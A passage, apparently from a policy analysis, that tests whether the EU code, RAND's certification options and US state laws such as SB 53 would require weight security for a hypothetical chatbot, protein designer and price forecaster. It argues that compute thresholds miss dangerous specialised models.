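| RAND's industry certification | Only if the company joins | Unlikely to apply, since it is meant for frontier developers |

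The European Code would probably lead to sensible security for the chatbot. Its provider would have to consider criminals and insiders, but could justify modest defences because a theft would do little public harm. RAND's mandatory option would require about the level of security that attacker interest suggests, but only because of how much compute the company used. The state laws would not cover the chatbot, but they would if it had been trained with twice as much compute, even if it was no more dangerous.

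None of the laws would cover the protein designer, because it isn't a general-purpose model. It would also be too small to reach the compute thresholds. The same limits exclude the trading firm's price forecaster, but that exclusion does no harm because the firm can protect its own secrets. The laws leave the choice of security level for the protein designer to a university that may struggle to protect the weights.

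Extending the present laws to every small model would burden the developers of thousands of harmless ones. A regulator could instead extend them only to specialised models that show dangerous biological ability in a test, whatever the model's size or its owner's revenue. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that general models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation, but it didn't mention specialised models.
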